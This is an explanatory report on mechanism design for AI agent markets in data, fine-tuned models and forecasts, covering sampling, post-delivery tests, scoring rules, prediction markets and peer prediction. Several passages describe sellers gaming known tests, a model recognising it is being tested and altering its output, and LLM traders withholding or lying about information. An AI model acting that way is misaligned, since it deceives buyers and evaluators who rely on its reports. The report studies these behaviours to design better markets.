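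In Project Deal, a better model was worth about the same to a seller ($2.68) as to a buyer ($2.45), and the difference is well within the margin of error. That market mostly tested haggling, where every dollar one side gains comes from the other, so there is no obvious reason for the gains to differ.

There is less reason to expect capability to help buyers and sellers equally in information markets. When a buyer can check a claim against a record, capability helps the buyer more. For example, a receipt shows that the agent has already paid, however persuasively the seller claims otherwise, and the best models in the Agent Money Benchmark almost never fell for such tricks. But the benchmark compared buyers of different strength against simulated sellers, so it did not test whether stronger sellers would have found better tricks.

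A more capable seller may gain more when the buyer cannot check the content, because it can argue more convincingly for an inflated forecast. The buyer can only reason about what the seller stands to gain. GPT-5.1 buyers did this badly in the credence-goods market, even though the calculation took only two lines. Buyers that use newer models may do better, but sellers will use those models too.

None of the four lines of work answers the question for sales of information. The credence-goods and product simulations used the same model for buyers and sellers, so their results show the effects of rules and instructions but not of differences in skill. Project Deal varied the skill of both sides, but its buyers could inspect the goods at the handover. A direct test would have strong and weak models sell forecasts to strong and weak buyers in all four combinations, under a payment rule that rewards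 exaggeration. The researchers would record each seller's private estimate before the sale, then compare what the buyers earned from their bets with what they would have earned had they known that estimate.

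## Testing data before or after purchase

A buyer can do little to test a single forecast, but it can check many rows of a dataset or test a trained model on many questions. It can run these tests on a free sample before paying, or after delivery, with the payment depending on the result.

### Free samples

Ananthakrishnan, Fallah and Jordan (2026), in *Signaling in Data Markets via Free Samples*, model a buyer that wants to estimate an unknown number from noisy measurements. All sellers' measurements are centred on the true number, but a good seller's vary less. Trade goes as follows:

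1. Each seller commits to giving away a certain number of measurements, up to a limit, before it knows how good its data will be for the next buyer.
2. A buyer arrives. Each seller learns its own quality and cost, sends the promised sample and quotes a cost.
3. The buyer judges each seller's quality by the variance of its sample (how widely the measurements are spread). It then buys from the seller with the best combination of estimated quality and cost.

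The buyer may use the sample only to judge quality, not in its final estimate. As with inspection and forgetting, this rule stops the buyer from keeping data it has not paid for.

Because sellers commit to a sample size before they know their quality, buyers can infer quality only from the sample's contents, not its size. Suppose half the sellers are good, with a variance of 1, and half are bad, with a variance of 9. A sample variance below about 2.5 is then evidence that the seller is good. With two measurements, 40% of bad sellers fall below that threshold by chance, and 12% of good sellers fall above it. With five measurements, these error rates drop to 11% and 4%. A larger sample can also provide stronger evidence that a seller is good. Two identical measurements raise the probability from 50% to 75%, while five raise it to 99%.

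Sellers may still prefer not to offer samples, because a buyer that knows the data is precise needs less of it. In the model, the buyer purchases an amount proportional to the square root of the variance it expects. Suppose 80% of sellers have a variance of 1 and the rest have a variance of 100. Without a sample, the buyer expects a variance of 20.8 and buys about 4.6 units, compared with one unit from a seller it knows has a variance of 1. If two sellers with equal costs both offer no sample, each sells 2.3 units on average. If only one offers a revealing sample, it sells one unit 80% of the time, or 0.8 on average, so neither seller offers one. With ten sellers, each would sell only 0.46 units on average if none offered a sample, so a seller does better by offering one.

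Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that, for any number of sellers, there are conditions under which nobody offers a sample. But for any given gap in quality, if there are enough sellers, they all give away as much as the limit allows. The researchers also ran simulations with a limit of five measurements. With ten sellers, the only stable outcome they found was every seller giving away all five. With fewer sellers and a large gap in quality, they also found outcomes in which every seller gave away two measurements or none.

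These results assume that sellers cannot choose which measurements to send. A bad seller that can choose could imitate a good one by drawing several batches and sending the most consistent. In the first example, doing this with ten batches of five raises its chance of passing from 11% to 67%. The buyer can prevent this by making the seller commit to the whole dataset before the buyer picks which rows to test. That doesn't help if the seller made up the entire dataset, or if all the measurements are wrong in the same direction, since such data can be very consistent.

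### Paying by the unit of information

Hu, Wainwright and Bates (2026), in *Buying Data of Unknown Quality*, put the test after delivery. Their buyer also wants to estimate a number. If it buys n data points with variance V at a price p each, its total loss is

β × V/n + p × n,

where V/n is the expected squared error and β is how much the buyer cares about accuracy. Halving the variance improves accuracy as much as doubling the amount of data, so p × V measures the price of a unit of information. Hu and colleagues call this the seller's score. If the buyer knows every seller's variance, it can use a second-price rule:

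1. Each seller quotes a price per data point, and the seller with the lowest score wins.
2. The buyer pays the winner the runner-up's score divided by the winner's variance for each data point.
3. The buyer purchases √β × V / √(runner-up's score) data points, the best amount at that price.

Suppose seller A has a cost of 2 and a variance of 2, and seller B has a cost of 1 and a variance of 9. If both quote their true costs, their scores are 4 and 9, so A wins despite being more expensive. The buyer pays A 9/2 = 4.50 per data point. If β is 90,000, the buyer purchases 300 × 2/3 = 200 data points for 900. A spends 400 and profits 500. A's quote affects whether it wins but not how much it earns if it wins, so it can't do better than quoting its true cost.

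*Do Data Valuations Make Good Data Prices?* (2025) shows that paying sellers according to how much their data improves the buyer's result gives them a reason to misreport their costs, because the payment depends on what they report.

The second-price rule fails if A can also misreport its variance. If A claims a variance of 1, its price doubles to 9 and the buyer purchases only 100 data points. A still receives 900 but spends only 200, so its profit rises to 700. The buyer pays the same amount for an estimate with twice the expected squared error.

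### Adding a test after delivery

To discourage the seller from understating the variance, the buyer estimates it from the delivered data. If the estimate is higher than the seller claimed, the buyer pays nothing and the seller bears its own costs. If the estimate were exact, honesty would be the seller's best choice, because understating the variance would forfeit the payment and overstating it would mean delivering more data for the same total payment.

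Because real estimates are noisy, an honest seller's estimated variance exceeds the true variance about half the time, so a strict test would reject about half of honest sellers. Under that test, an honest winner whose score was more than half the runner-up's would lose money on average. Hu and colleagues therefore suggest allowing for enough sampling error that an honest seller fails only about 5% of the time.

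They prove that sellers then have a good "near-truthful" report. A seller with cost c and variance V quotes

price = c / (1 − λ)  variance = V + τ.

Here τ is a small safety margin, and λ is an upper limit on the chance of failing the test despite that margin. The higher price compensates the seller for that risk. If τ is 0.1 and λ is 4%, seller A reports a cost of 2.08 and a variance of 2.1. Both adjustments shrink to zero as the buyer purchases more data. On average, a seller that reports this way doesn't lose money, and no other report earns it more than slightly extra, whatever the other sellers report.

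That amount is small relative to the size of the contract, so it could still be a lot of money on a large contract. The theorem also doesn't show that sellers will choose the near-truthful report, only that they would gain little by choosing another.

For the buyer, the natural comparison is with knowing everything and paying the best seller only its cost. If s₁ and s₂ are the best and second-best honest scores, the buyer's loss exceeds that ideal by a fraction of at most

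√(s₂/s₁) − 1 + a term that shrinks in proportion to √(log N / N),

where N is the least the buyer will purchase. In the example, the first part is √(9/4) − 1 = 50%. Buying more data doesn't reduce it, but a closer competitor would. The last term comes from the noisy test, and falls by a factor of about seven as N rises from 100 to 10,000. This rate requires large errors in the estimated variance to be very rare.

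The proofs need several assumptions:

- Costs and variances lie between known positive limits, and each seller's true values are below the upper limits, which leaves room for the adjustments.
- The estimated variance gets as close as desired to the true one as the amount of data grows. A seller that fabricates consistent data would break this assumption.
- Quality is a single number that the seller knows and cannot change. The model therefore covers adverse selection but not moral hazard.

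The buyer must also apply the test honestly. Hu and colleagues let the buyer keep the data after a failed test, so a buyer that runs its own test could get data for free by claiming that honest sellers' data failed.

A simulation based on real image labels illustrates the rule. Sellers claim a certain number of independent human labels per image, and they could inflate that number by reusing labels. Without a test, a seller does best to claim as many as possible. With a strict test, it does best to claim far fewer than it has, and with a lenient test only slightly fewer. The simulation calculates a single seller's best claim when all the others are honest, so it doesn't show how real sellers would behave.

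### A marketplace for fine-tuned models

A fine-tuned model is a general model trained further on someone's own data. A buyer that wants a model to write in a certain style can save computing by starting from a fine-tuned model with a similar style. In *LLM eBay*, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose a marketplace for such models. A separate program turns samples of text into a list of numbers that represents their style, and sellers publish these numbers for their models. A seller can attract more buyers by claiming a popular style that its model doesn't have.

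To check the claim, the platform runs the model on hidden prompts and measures the style of the output. It shows buyers the average of the claimed and measured styles, which lets half of any exaggeration through. It also adjusts the seller's payment. If style were a single number, with a claim r and a measurement y, the payment for each sale at a price p would be

p + 0.6p × (2ry − r²),

where the platform counts any score in the brackets below −0.2 as −0.2, so that one unlucky measurement cannot ruin an honest seller. If measurements average out to the true style, the score is highest on average when the claim is true.

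But a seller also cares about how many copies it sells. Suppose the price is 10, each sale costs the seller 8, and the true style is 1. An honest seller receives 16 per sale and earns 8. A seller that claims 1.5 receives 14.50 and earns 6.50. The lie increases total profit if it raises sales by more than about 23%. Shen and colleagues prove that, in general, honesty is a seller's best choice only if no lie attracts enough extra buyers to make up for the lower score.

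In their simulations, the average error in sellers' claims was 0.424 without any checks and 0.015 under the proposed rule. This is weak evidence that the rule makes sellers honest, because the researchers programmed dishonest sellers to exaggerate less when the score had more effect on payments. In another simulation, the error was only 0.014 even when the score had no effect on payments.

Another test used real models and offered buyers with three different tasks eight fine-tuned versions of each of two small base models. Buyers that used the marketplace's rule needed an average of 366 training steps, compared with 400 for buyers that relied on sellers' claims, a reduction of 8.5% (95% confidence interval 1.0% to 15.9%). Buyers that used the measured style while sellers received a flat price needed about 380 steps, so more than half of the reduction came from measurement alone. The platform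 checks only style, so an inaccurate or unsafe model could pass.

### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose a seller gains 20 from a false claim, for example by flipping coins instead of spending 20 on the work. A test catches the claim with probability d, and the seller then pays a penalty F. Lying doesn't pay if

d × F ≥ 20, or F ≥ 20/d.

Suppose a seller gains 20 by lying about its data. If the test always catches the lie, a penalty of 20 is enough to cancel that gain. If the buyer tests only one sale in ten and the test catches half of false claims, the chance of catching a lie, d, is 0.05 and the penalty has to be 400. If a seller that is caught also has to give back the 20, the penalty can be 20 lower. Either way, the buyer may want the seller to deposit the penalty in advance.

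Tests also fail some honest sellers. If an honest seller fails with probability a and a dishonest one with probability d, lying increases the expected penalty by only (d − a) × F, where F is the penalty for failing. To offset a gain of 20 from lying, F must be at least 20/(d − a). Suppose a buyer tests a model on 20 yes-or-no questions and requires 14 correct answers. A model that guesses at random fails 94% of the time, and one with 80% accuracy fails 9% of the time. A penalty of 24 is then enough to deter lying, and an honest seller of the 80% model pays about 2 on average.

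### Tests that sellers know in advance

If sellers know the 20 questions, a dishonest one can make 50 models that answer at random, try them all on the test and submit one that passes. The chance that at least one passes is 95%, so d drops from 94% to 5%. Honest sellers fail 9% of the time, so any penalty for failing would hit them more often than dishonest sellers, and no penalty can work. On 20 new questions, the submitted model would again fail 94% of the time.

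Selecting data to suit a known test can mislead even when nobody is cheating. *DAVED* (2024) found that common methods of choosing data by how well it fits a small test set did poorly on new data, and that some did worse than choosing at random.

Measures calculated from a dataset alone are also easy to manipulate. *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* (2026) shows that sellers can raise some of these measures by duplicating rows or adding arbitrary ones. Some measures also ignore the outcomes the buyer wants to predict, so a dataset of houses would score just as well with false prices. According to *Data Measurements for Decentralized Data Markets* (2024), a buyer can make relevance harder to fake by not revealing what its own data looks like, but this doesn't protect measures of diversity, which don't depend on the buyer's data.

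Whoever calculates the value of a dataset can also manipulate that value. *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (2025) shows that a common family of valuation methods leaves many choices open, such as how to weigh false positives against false negatives, and that the person doing the valuation can search the reasonable options for one that favours particular sellers.

*Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* recommends making the value depend on something the seller cannot see, such as a hidden test set or other sellers' data. But a seller that can keep resubmitting can still pass a hidden test by luck. A seller that submits 50 coin-flipping models to the same hidden test, and learns each time whether it passed, has the same 95% chance of success. The buyer therefore has to either limit attempts or draw new questions for each attempt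 and charge a penalty for each failure.

Shen and colleagues simulated leaks of their hidden prompts. When a quarter of the prompts leaked, buyers still got over 96% of the benefit they would have had with perfect information. When three-quarters leaked, they got 61%. Keeping the prompts secret also doesn't help if a model can recognise that it is being tested and change its style. In a simulation where sellers could completely control what the platform measured, buyers got 69% of that benefit.

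A buyer can also reduce manipulation by relying less on the test. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) shows that data becomes less informative as decisions depend on it more, so a decision-maker should commit to using it less than would otherwise seem best. For example, if a buyer pays 20 extra for a high score, a seller can profitably spend up to 20 to fake one. If the buyer pays only 5 extra, sellers for whom faking costs more than 5 will stop, and a high score becomes better evidence of quality. But the smaller bonus also gives honest sellers less reason to improve their data.

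## Paying for forecasts once the outcome is known

In one respect, a forecast is easier to test than a dataset. The answer can't leak, because usually nobody knows it when the seller makes the forecast, and the buyer can wait for the event and pay according to how good the forecast was. The hard part is choosing the payment rule. One obvious rule pays the seller the probability it gave to whatever happened, but this rewards exaggeration. A report of 70% earns 0.70 if the event happens and 0.30 if it doesn't, so a seller that believes the probability is 70% earns 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average by reporting 70%, but 0.70 by reporting 100%.

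### Proper scoring rules

A proper scoring rule is a payment for a probability forecast whose expected value is highest when the forecaster reports its real belief. A common one is the quadratic rule, which Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, trace to the meteorologist Glenn Brier in 1950. If y is the reported probability, and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, then

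score = 1 − (y − x)².

A seller that believes the probability is p expects to score

p × [1 − (1 − y)²] + (1 − p) × [1 − y²] = 1 − p(1 − p) − (y − p)².

Only the last term depends on the report. It is zero if the seller reports y = p, and any other report lowers the expected score. A seller whose belief is 0.7 earns 1 − 0.21 = 0.79 on average by reporting 0.7, but 0.79 − 0.09 = 0.70 by reporting 1. The log score, used in an earlier example to measure the buyer's gains, is also proper.

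A scoring rule can also pay for effort. A forecaster that does no work can report 50% and score 0.75 for certain, while one with the 80% signal scores 0.84 on average. The work adds 0.09 to the score, so if it costs 20, the buyer has to multiply the score by at least 222 to make the work worthwhile. To avoid paying about 167 for a report of 50%, the buyer can subtract 0.75 from every score before multiplying, which doesn't change the best report.

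Suppose the buyer does this and multiplies by 250. A seller that reports 80% receives 52.50 if the event happens and owes 97.50 if it doesn't. If it has done the work, it receives 22.50 on average and keeps 2.50 after costs, while the buyer keeps 7.50 of the 30 that the signal is worth. A seller that claims 80% without doing the work loses 22.50 on average, so the rule discourages both lying and skipping the work.

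### When the seller has another stake

The proof assumes that the seller gains nothing from its report except the score. Suppose it also holds four shares that pay 1 each if the event happens, and can sell them at whatever probability the buyer comes to believe. Raising the reported probability from 0 to 1 would then be worth k = 4 to the seller. If the buyer pays w times the quadratic score, the seller expects a total of

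w × [1 − p(1 − p) − (y − p)²] + k × y.

A slightly higher report brings in k per unit of probability and costs 2w(y − p). The seller does best where the two are equal, at

y = p + k/(2w),

or at 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With a belief of 0.7, w = 10 and k = 4, it reports 0.9. It gains 0.80 on the shares and loses only 0.40 on the score.

Even a small stake causes some exaggeration, because a slight exaggeration barely lowers the score. Here the first percentage point lowers the score by 0.001 and brings in 0.04. To limit the exaggeration to one percentage point, the buyer would have to raise w from 10 to 200.

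A buyer that knows the seller's stake can subtract 20 percentage points from the report instead. This works better than it did with the biased advisor, who could send any message without penalty. Here the seller has no reason to respond by adding more, because each further point would still lower its score by more than it gains from the exaggeration. But the correction fails at the top of the scale, since a seller reports 100% whether it believes 80% or 95%.

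Stakes that depend on a decision can be harder to guard against. Suppose a principal will act only if the reported probability exceeds 80%. A seller that believes 70% can get the principal to act by reporting just over 80%. When w is 10, this lowers the seller's expected score by about 0.10, so any larger commission gives it a reason to exaggerate. *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (2023) points out that the standard work on scoring rules and prediction markets doesn't model the decision a forecast informs, and so leaves out stakes like this one.

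### Prizes for the best forecaster

Buyers often prefer to reward only the best forecaster, for example by sending all their business to the agent at the top of a leaderboard. This weakens the incentive to report honestly, even if the leaderboard uses a proper score. In an example from Witkowski and colleagues, one forecaster believes an event is 80% likely and another believes it is 90% likely. If both are honest, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which it thinks is 20% likely. If it reports 95% instead, it wins whenever the event happens, which it thinks is 80% likely.

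The winner of a 2017 contest to predict college basketball games told the organisers that he had modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games. He then searched for the entry most likely to win a prize rather than the most accurate one.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that a contest can make honesty strictly the best choice only if it picks its winner with some randomness. They propose a lottery in which each of n forecasters starts with a 1/n chance of winning. The organiser then adjusts that chance by 1/n times the difference between the forecaster's score and the average score of the others. In the example, the first forecaster expects a 50.5% chance of winning if it is honest and 49.4% if it reports 95%.

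The drawback is that a lottery on one event is close to a coin toss, as those figures show. With many independent events, the organiser can hold one lottery per event and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The chance of picking the most accurate forecaster then approaches 100% as the number of events grows.

### Sellers who leave before the outcome

A seller that gets its whole fee on delivery, as in a standard x402 purchase, earns the same amount whether its forecast is right or wrong. If it can also owe money, it may disappear instead of paying. Under the rule with the multiplier of 250, a seller could do no work and report 100%. It would collect 62.50 if the event happened and disappear if it didn't, for an average of 31.25 at even odds, compared with the 2.50 an honest seller keeps.

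The buyer can ask for a deposit, but it has to cover the worst case. A seller that reports 100% and is wrong owes 187.50 under this rule. Under the log score it would owe an unlimited amount, so no deposit is enough unless the buyer refuses extreme reports.

The buyer could also use a score that is never negative, put the largest possible payment in escrow, and, after the event, release what the seller has earned. The seller then never owes money, so it cannot default. But the buyer again pays for uninformative reports of 50%, and the seller may wait months for its money and has to trust whoever records the outcome.

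### Paying through a market

The economist Robin Hanson proposed the market scoring rule in 2003. It lets many forecasters share one payment and collects in advance what they might owe. As *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions* (2018) explains, a trader replaces the market's current probability with its own. Once the outcome is known, the trader receives the score of its new forecast minus the score of the one it replaced. It cannot change the replaced forecast's score, so if it expects to trade only once, it does best to set the probability it actually believes.

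The logarithmic version is the most common, and Galanis used it in the experiment with AI traders. An automated market maker sells "yes" shares and "no" shares, each of which pays 1 if it turns out to be right. If it has sold Y of the first and N of the second, then

total paid in so far = b × ln(e^(Y/b) + e^(N/b)), minus its value at the start

price of yes = e^(Y/b) / (e^(Y/b) + e^(N/b)).

The number b sets how many shares it takes to move the price. Suppose b is 100 and the price starts at 0.50. An agent with the 80% signal hears "good" and buys until the price reaches 0.80:

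- It buys 100 × ln 4, or about 138.60 shares, for 91.60.
- If the answer is yes, it receives 138.60 and makes a profit of 47, which equals 100 × ln(0.8/0.5).
- If the answer is no, it loses the 91.60, which equals 100 × ln(0.5/0.2).
- On average it makes 19.30.

The agent pays its maximum possible loss before it learns the outcome, so it can disappear without harming anyone. However, it needs 91.60 in its wallet to earn 19.30.

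Suppose a second trader then moves the price from 0.80 to 0.95. If the answer is yes, it earns 100 × ln(0.95/0.8), or 17.2. *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* (2010) describes each trader as in effect paying the previous trader's score, so the sponsor pays only for the move from the first price to the last. In this example, the sponsor pays 47 + 17.2 = 64.2. The most it can lose is b × ln 2, or 69.3, however many traders take part.

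The sponsor's choice of b determines how much information it can buy. At b = 100, the 80% signal earns 19.30, so no trader would spend 20 to produce it. To buy that signal, the sponsor would have to raise b to about 104 and accept a maximum loss of 72.

### Waiting and bluffing

A trader that can trade more than once may do better by hiding what it knows. Suppose the answer is yes only if two coins both land heads, two traders each see one coin, and the price starts at 0.25. The first trader sees heads, so it puts the chance of yes at 50%. With b at 100, moving the price to 0.50 earns it about 14 on average.

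If the first trader waits instead, the second trader moves first. Assuming the second trader infers nothing from the first trader's silence, it moves the price to 0.50 if it saw heads and to almost zero if it saw tails. The first trader then knows both coins. Half the time it can push the price from 0.50 to almost 1 and earn about 69, for an average of 35. The second trader has the same reason to wait, so the price may not move until just before the market closes. Waiting is profitable here because the two pieces of information are worth more together. If both traders had seen the same coin, the one that waited would have no new information to trade on.

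Bluffing is riskier. Suppose an agent believes 80% when the price is 0.50. An honest purchase earns 19.30 on average. If it first sells down to 0.20, it expects to lose 63.90 on that trade, and then it buys back up to 0.80. The result depends on what others do in between:

- If nobody trades, it earns 83.20 on the way back, which leaves the same 19.30 in total.
- If another trader takes the fall as news and pushes the price on to 0.10, it earns 72.40 in total.
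- If another trader corrects the price to 0.50, it loses 44.60 in total.

Ghoneim and Williamson (2012), in *Strategy-Proof Prediction Markets*, find three conditions that are together necessary and sufficient for honest trading in such markets, and consider them hard to satisfy in real life. They design markets where trading stays honest without these conditions, but prove that this necessarily increases the sponsor's maximum loss.

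### Whether manipulation corrects itself

Some traders will lose money in the market because the price they create benefits them elsewhere. With b at 100, pushing an accurate price of 0.70 up to 0.75 costs a manipulator only 0.64 on average. The traditional reply is that anyone who notices the error can profit by correcting it. Much of the earlier research concluded that later traders quickly undo manipulation. When the economist Colin Camerer placed random bets on racehorses and cancelled them about 12 minutes later, the effect on the odds seemed to be gone within about 20 minutes.

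Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested this on 817 markets on Manifold, a site that then used a play currency its users could donate to charity. In each market they randomly bet the price up by five percentage points, bet it down by five points, or did nothing. This opened a gap of ten points between the first two groups, which shrank slowly:

| Time since the bets | Remaining gap (percentage points) |
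|---|---|
| 1 week | 7.5 |
| 30 days | 6.9 |
| 60 days | 5.6 |

The last figure includes 46 markets that had already resolved. Among those still open, the gap was 5.9 points. Prices recovered faster in markets with more traders or more activity. They also recovered faster when the question appeared on Metaculus, another forecasting site, where traders could look up an independent estimate. A follow-up with a currency that users could exchange for dollars gave broadly similar results.

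These markets were small, with 27 traders on average, and the researchers excluded any market where a five-point move would have cost more than $2 worth of the currency. Still, one should expect this persistence when information is costly. A trader that corrects the price from 0.75 back to 0.70 expects to earn the 0.64 that the manipulator lost, minus the cost of finding out that the price is wrong. If that cost exceeds 0.64, no trader has a reason to check. Traders may also take the new price as a sign that somebody knows something. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that a much larger shock would have looked less plausible and persisted less.

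Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, reach a more reassuring result with a computer simulation. One rich trader, or "whale", holds a fixed and mistaken view of an election, and 100 well-informed traders bet alongside it. The whale needed about 40% of all the money in the market to cause a meaningful error. A simplified version of the model gives the size of the error as

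price error = whale's share of the money × error in the whale's valuation.

A trader who has 40% of the money and a valuation ten points too high raises the price by four points. The error lasted longer when other traders were slow to change their minds or gave a lot of weight to the market price. Well-informed traders made money from this trader's mistake.

Smart and colleagues call such distortions temporary, though by their formula the error lasts as long as the whale keeps its opinion and its share of the money. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because the simulated traders are given a fresh reading of the truth at every step, while Manifold's traders had to do their own research for a tiny reward. Small markets between AI agents will resemble Manifold unless research is very cheap. It may well be, since an agent could check thousands of prices a day, but agents that take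 their estimates from the market price would make the problem worse.

The simulation also leaves out any gain the whale might make outside the market, which is the usual reason to manipulate a price. Large bets don't prove manipulation. In 2024 a French trader on Polymarket bet about $45 million on Donald Trump. The bets raised Trump's odds for a time, and he won the election.

Some traders can change the outcome as well as the price. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (Chakraborty and Das, 2014) models traders who bet on a vote and then cast votes in it. An agent that publishes datasets could similarly bet that a release will be late and then delay it. No scoring rule prevents this, because the forecast is accurate.

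### AI traders with private information

In theory, the price in Galanis's experiment should have come to reflect the truth even if traders waited or bluffed. The experiment's questions satisfy a condition called separability, which guarantees this in every equilibrium among rational traders, whether they care only about the current trade or about all later ones too. But the result assumes unlimited trading, and the experiment gave each of the three agents only one to three turns.

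The agents knew the rule that turned three yes-or-no signals into an answer. The table shows how often the final price came within 0.1 of the truth for the four strongest teams in January 2026 and for teams of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in April.

| Set-up | The answer is yes if | Actual signals | Each agent sees | January | April |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | At least two signals are yes | All yes | One signal | 66% | 81% |
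| Medium | All three are yes | One no | One signal | 87% | 100% |
| Hard | All three are yes | All yes | One signal | 44% | 51% |
| Very hard | Exactly two are yes | All yes | The other two agents' signals | 22% | 17% |

In the easy set-up, the first agent sees a yes and should move the price to 0.75. The second agent can work out from that price that the first saw a yes, and since it also sees a yes, it knows the answer.

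The very hard set-up requires an agent to learn from a price that doesn't move. Call the signals A, B and C:

1. The first agent sees that B and C are both yes. The answer depends on A, so it sets the price at 0.50. If B and C had both been no, it would have set the price at zero, so everyone learns that at least one of them is yes.
2. The second agent sees A and C. If C had been no, it would have known that B was yes, and therefore the answer. It leaves the price at 0.50, which shows that C is yes.
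3. The third agent sees that A and B are yes and can now infer that C is too. All three are yes, so the answer is no and the price should fall to zero.

This is a version of a well-known logic puzzle about people who can see everyone's hat but their own. The January models could describe the puzzle when Galanis asked about it, but none appeared to recognise it in the market. People also struggle with more than about two steps of reasoning about what others know.

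Across all the January teams, 30% of the very hard markets ended confidently wrong, meaning within 0.1 of the wrong answer, and 38% ended near 0.5. In April, 10% ended confidently wrong and 66% ended near 0.5. This is safer for anyone who bets on the price, but a price of 0.5 doesn't help them choose an answer. The strongest January teams were already confidently wrong in only 9% of these markets, so the newer models did no better than them on this measure. Models released since April may improve on this.

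Galanis told some agents to maximise their profit in the current round and others to maximise it over all rounds, taking into account how their trades would affect other agents' beliefs. The choice of instruction had no detectable effect on accuracy, though the test could have detected only a large average effect, not a small one. Since theory also predicts no effect, the result alone doesn't show whether the agents were trading strategically.

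Their messages suggest they weren't planning ahead. In markets that allowed public comments, another model judged whether each comment revealed the agent's signal, withheld it or lied about it. An agent can reveal its signal at no cost on its last turn, but the first two agents did not become noticeably more open on theirs. Agents were instead more open in rounds 3, 6 and 9, which were the possible lengths of a market, even in round 6 of a nine-round market. (Those were always the third agent's turns, so its position may also have played a part.)

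In a later set of markets, Galanis told the agents the results of the first set, including that comments had not affected accuracy. The agents then withheld information or lied more often, and accuracy did not improve. A principal should therefore not assume that an agent will be open just because nobody told it to be strategic.

The agents also lost money. Each started with £1,000, and those in the first set lost £46 on average. Only the agents that traded third made an average profit. Under a market scoring rule, traders' combined profit depends only on the first and last prices, so when the last price is wrong, the sponsor pays less or even makes money. This protects the sponsor's budget, but operators may not keep funding agents that lose money.

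### Paying for reports or for new evidence

Every payment described so far depends on somebody recording the right outcome, though designs such as the one in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023) try to work without a recorded outcome. When an outcome is disputed, a market may pay agents to gather evidence to settle it.

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Market Is the Reward*, simulated this in November 2026. Each simulated world had up to 60 contracts on whether a particular dataset would be released within 12 days. A sponsor with a fixed budget paid for a market maker, a monitor to collect evidence, and a reviewer to settle the contracts. Contracts averaged about three independent sources each, and other sites repeated each source about twice without adding information.

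The researchers paid the monitor either for every report or only for new evidence, and it posted repetitions only when paid for every report. Paying for every report raised the number of wrongly settled contracts from 0.80 to 2.22 per world, with increases in 34 of 40 worlds. The repetitions did harm because the reviewer spent effort reading them and had less left for judging the contracts.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this result is largely built into the simulation. The monitor posts repetitions because the model makes them profitable, and the reviewer makes more mistakes because reading them uses up effort in the model. The numbers illustrate how one bad incentive can spread through a market, but they don't estimate how large the effect would be in a real one.

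Paying for new evidence also helped less overall than the drop in wrong settlements would imply. The researchers scored each world by how much its prices improved on the starting forecasts, minus 0.5 for each wrong settlement. Fewer wrong settlements should have raised this score by about 0.7, but the score rose only from 2.62 to 2.71, so the improvement in prices must have shrunk by about 0.6.

In a separate test, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku 4.5 read the evidence as news items and estimated the probabilities for 180 contracts. The simulation had assumed that weaker agents would count each repeat as fresh evidence, but neither model did so to any great extent, and repetition barely affected their accuracy. The payment rule still affected who profited. When the monitor was paid for new evidence, principals with Sonnet earned about 12.5 more per episode than those with Haiku. The difference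 fell to 2.9, which is within the margin of error, when the monitor was paid per report. The researchers did not establish why.

Under a market scoring rule, traders earn nothing for repeating information the price already reflects, because it gives them no reason to move the price. A sponsor that pays for evidence directly has to decide which evidence is new. The simulated sponsor knew which reports were repeats, but a real sponsor would have to recognise the same fact in different words, and sellers would profit from disguising it.

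## Paying for reports when the truth is never observed

Scoring rules and ordinary prediction markets depend on someone recording the outcome, and for some questions nobody can. A buyer may want to know what would have happened under a policy it did not choose, or what will happen in a hundred years. Sometimes the outcome makes the payment worthless. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives the example of a firm that asks how likely it is to go bankrupt. A forecaster that won't get paid if the firm fails does best to answer zero.

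When the truth is never observed, a buyer can put the same question to several agents and pay each one according to how its answer relates to the others'. Economists call this peer prediction. The buyer has to pay for at least two answers and needs a payment rule that rewards true answers, not just matching ones.

### Why paying for agreement fails

Suppose a buyer asks two agents whether a dataset is good, knowing that 80% of such datasets are. Each agent examines the dataset separately and gets a signal, "high" for good or "low" for bad, that is right 70% of the time. The buyer pays each agent 1 if their reports match.

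An agent that sees "low" can work out what its peer probably saw:

- "Low" signals come up 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 38% of the time, and 24 of those 38 points come from good datasets. The dataset is therefore still good with probability 0.24/0.38, or about 0.63.
- The peer sees "high" with probability 0.63 × 0.7 + 0.37 × 0.3, or about 0.55.

If the peer is honest, an agent that sees "low" earns 0.55 on average by reporting "high" and 0.45 by reporting "low", so it reports "high". An agent that sees "high" also reports "high". The buyer therefore receives the same report about every dataset and learns nothing from it.

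Paying people when their reports agree discourages them from reporting the specialist knowledge that makes an expert worth paying. In Lehmann's example, two people label a picture of a lynx, and one of them recognises it as an Iberian lynx. That person does better to write "lynx", because the other is unlikely to know the species. *Mantic Monday 11/1/21* (2021) makes the same point about forecasters, who have a reason to ignore a clever argument if nobody else will think of it.

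### Scoring the forecast that a report implies

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, solve this problem by treating each report as a forecast of the peer's report:

1. The agent reports "high" or "low".
2. The buyer works out how likely the peer is to report "high", given that report. In the example, the probability is 0.66 after "high" and 0.55 after "low".
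3. The buyer scores this probability against what the peer actually reports, using a proper scoring rule.

With the quadratic rule from the last section, the agent earns these amounts:

| | Peer reports "high" | Peer reports "low" |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reports "high" | 0.885 | 0.563 |
| Agent reports "low" | 0.800 | 0.695 |

An agent that reports "low" earns more when its peer reports "high", because the peer is more likely to report "high" whichever signal the agent saw. Telling the truth still earns more on average. An agent that saw "low" expects to earn 0.753 by reporting "low" and 0.741 by reporting "high". An agent that saw "high" expects to earn 0.776 by reporting "high" and 0.764 by reporting "low".

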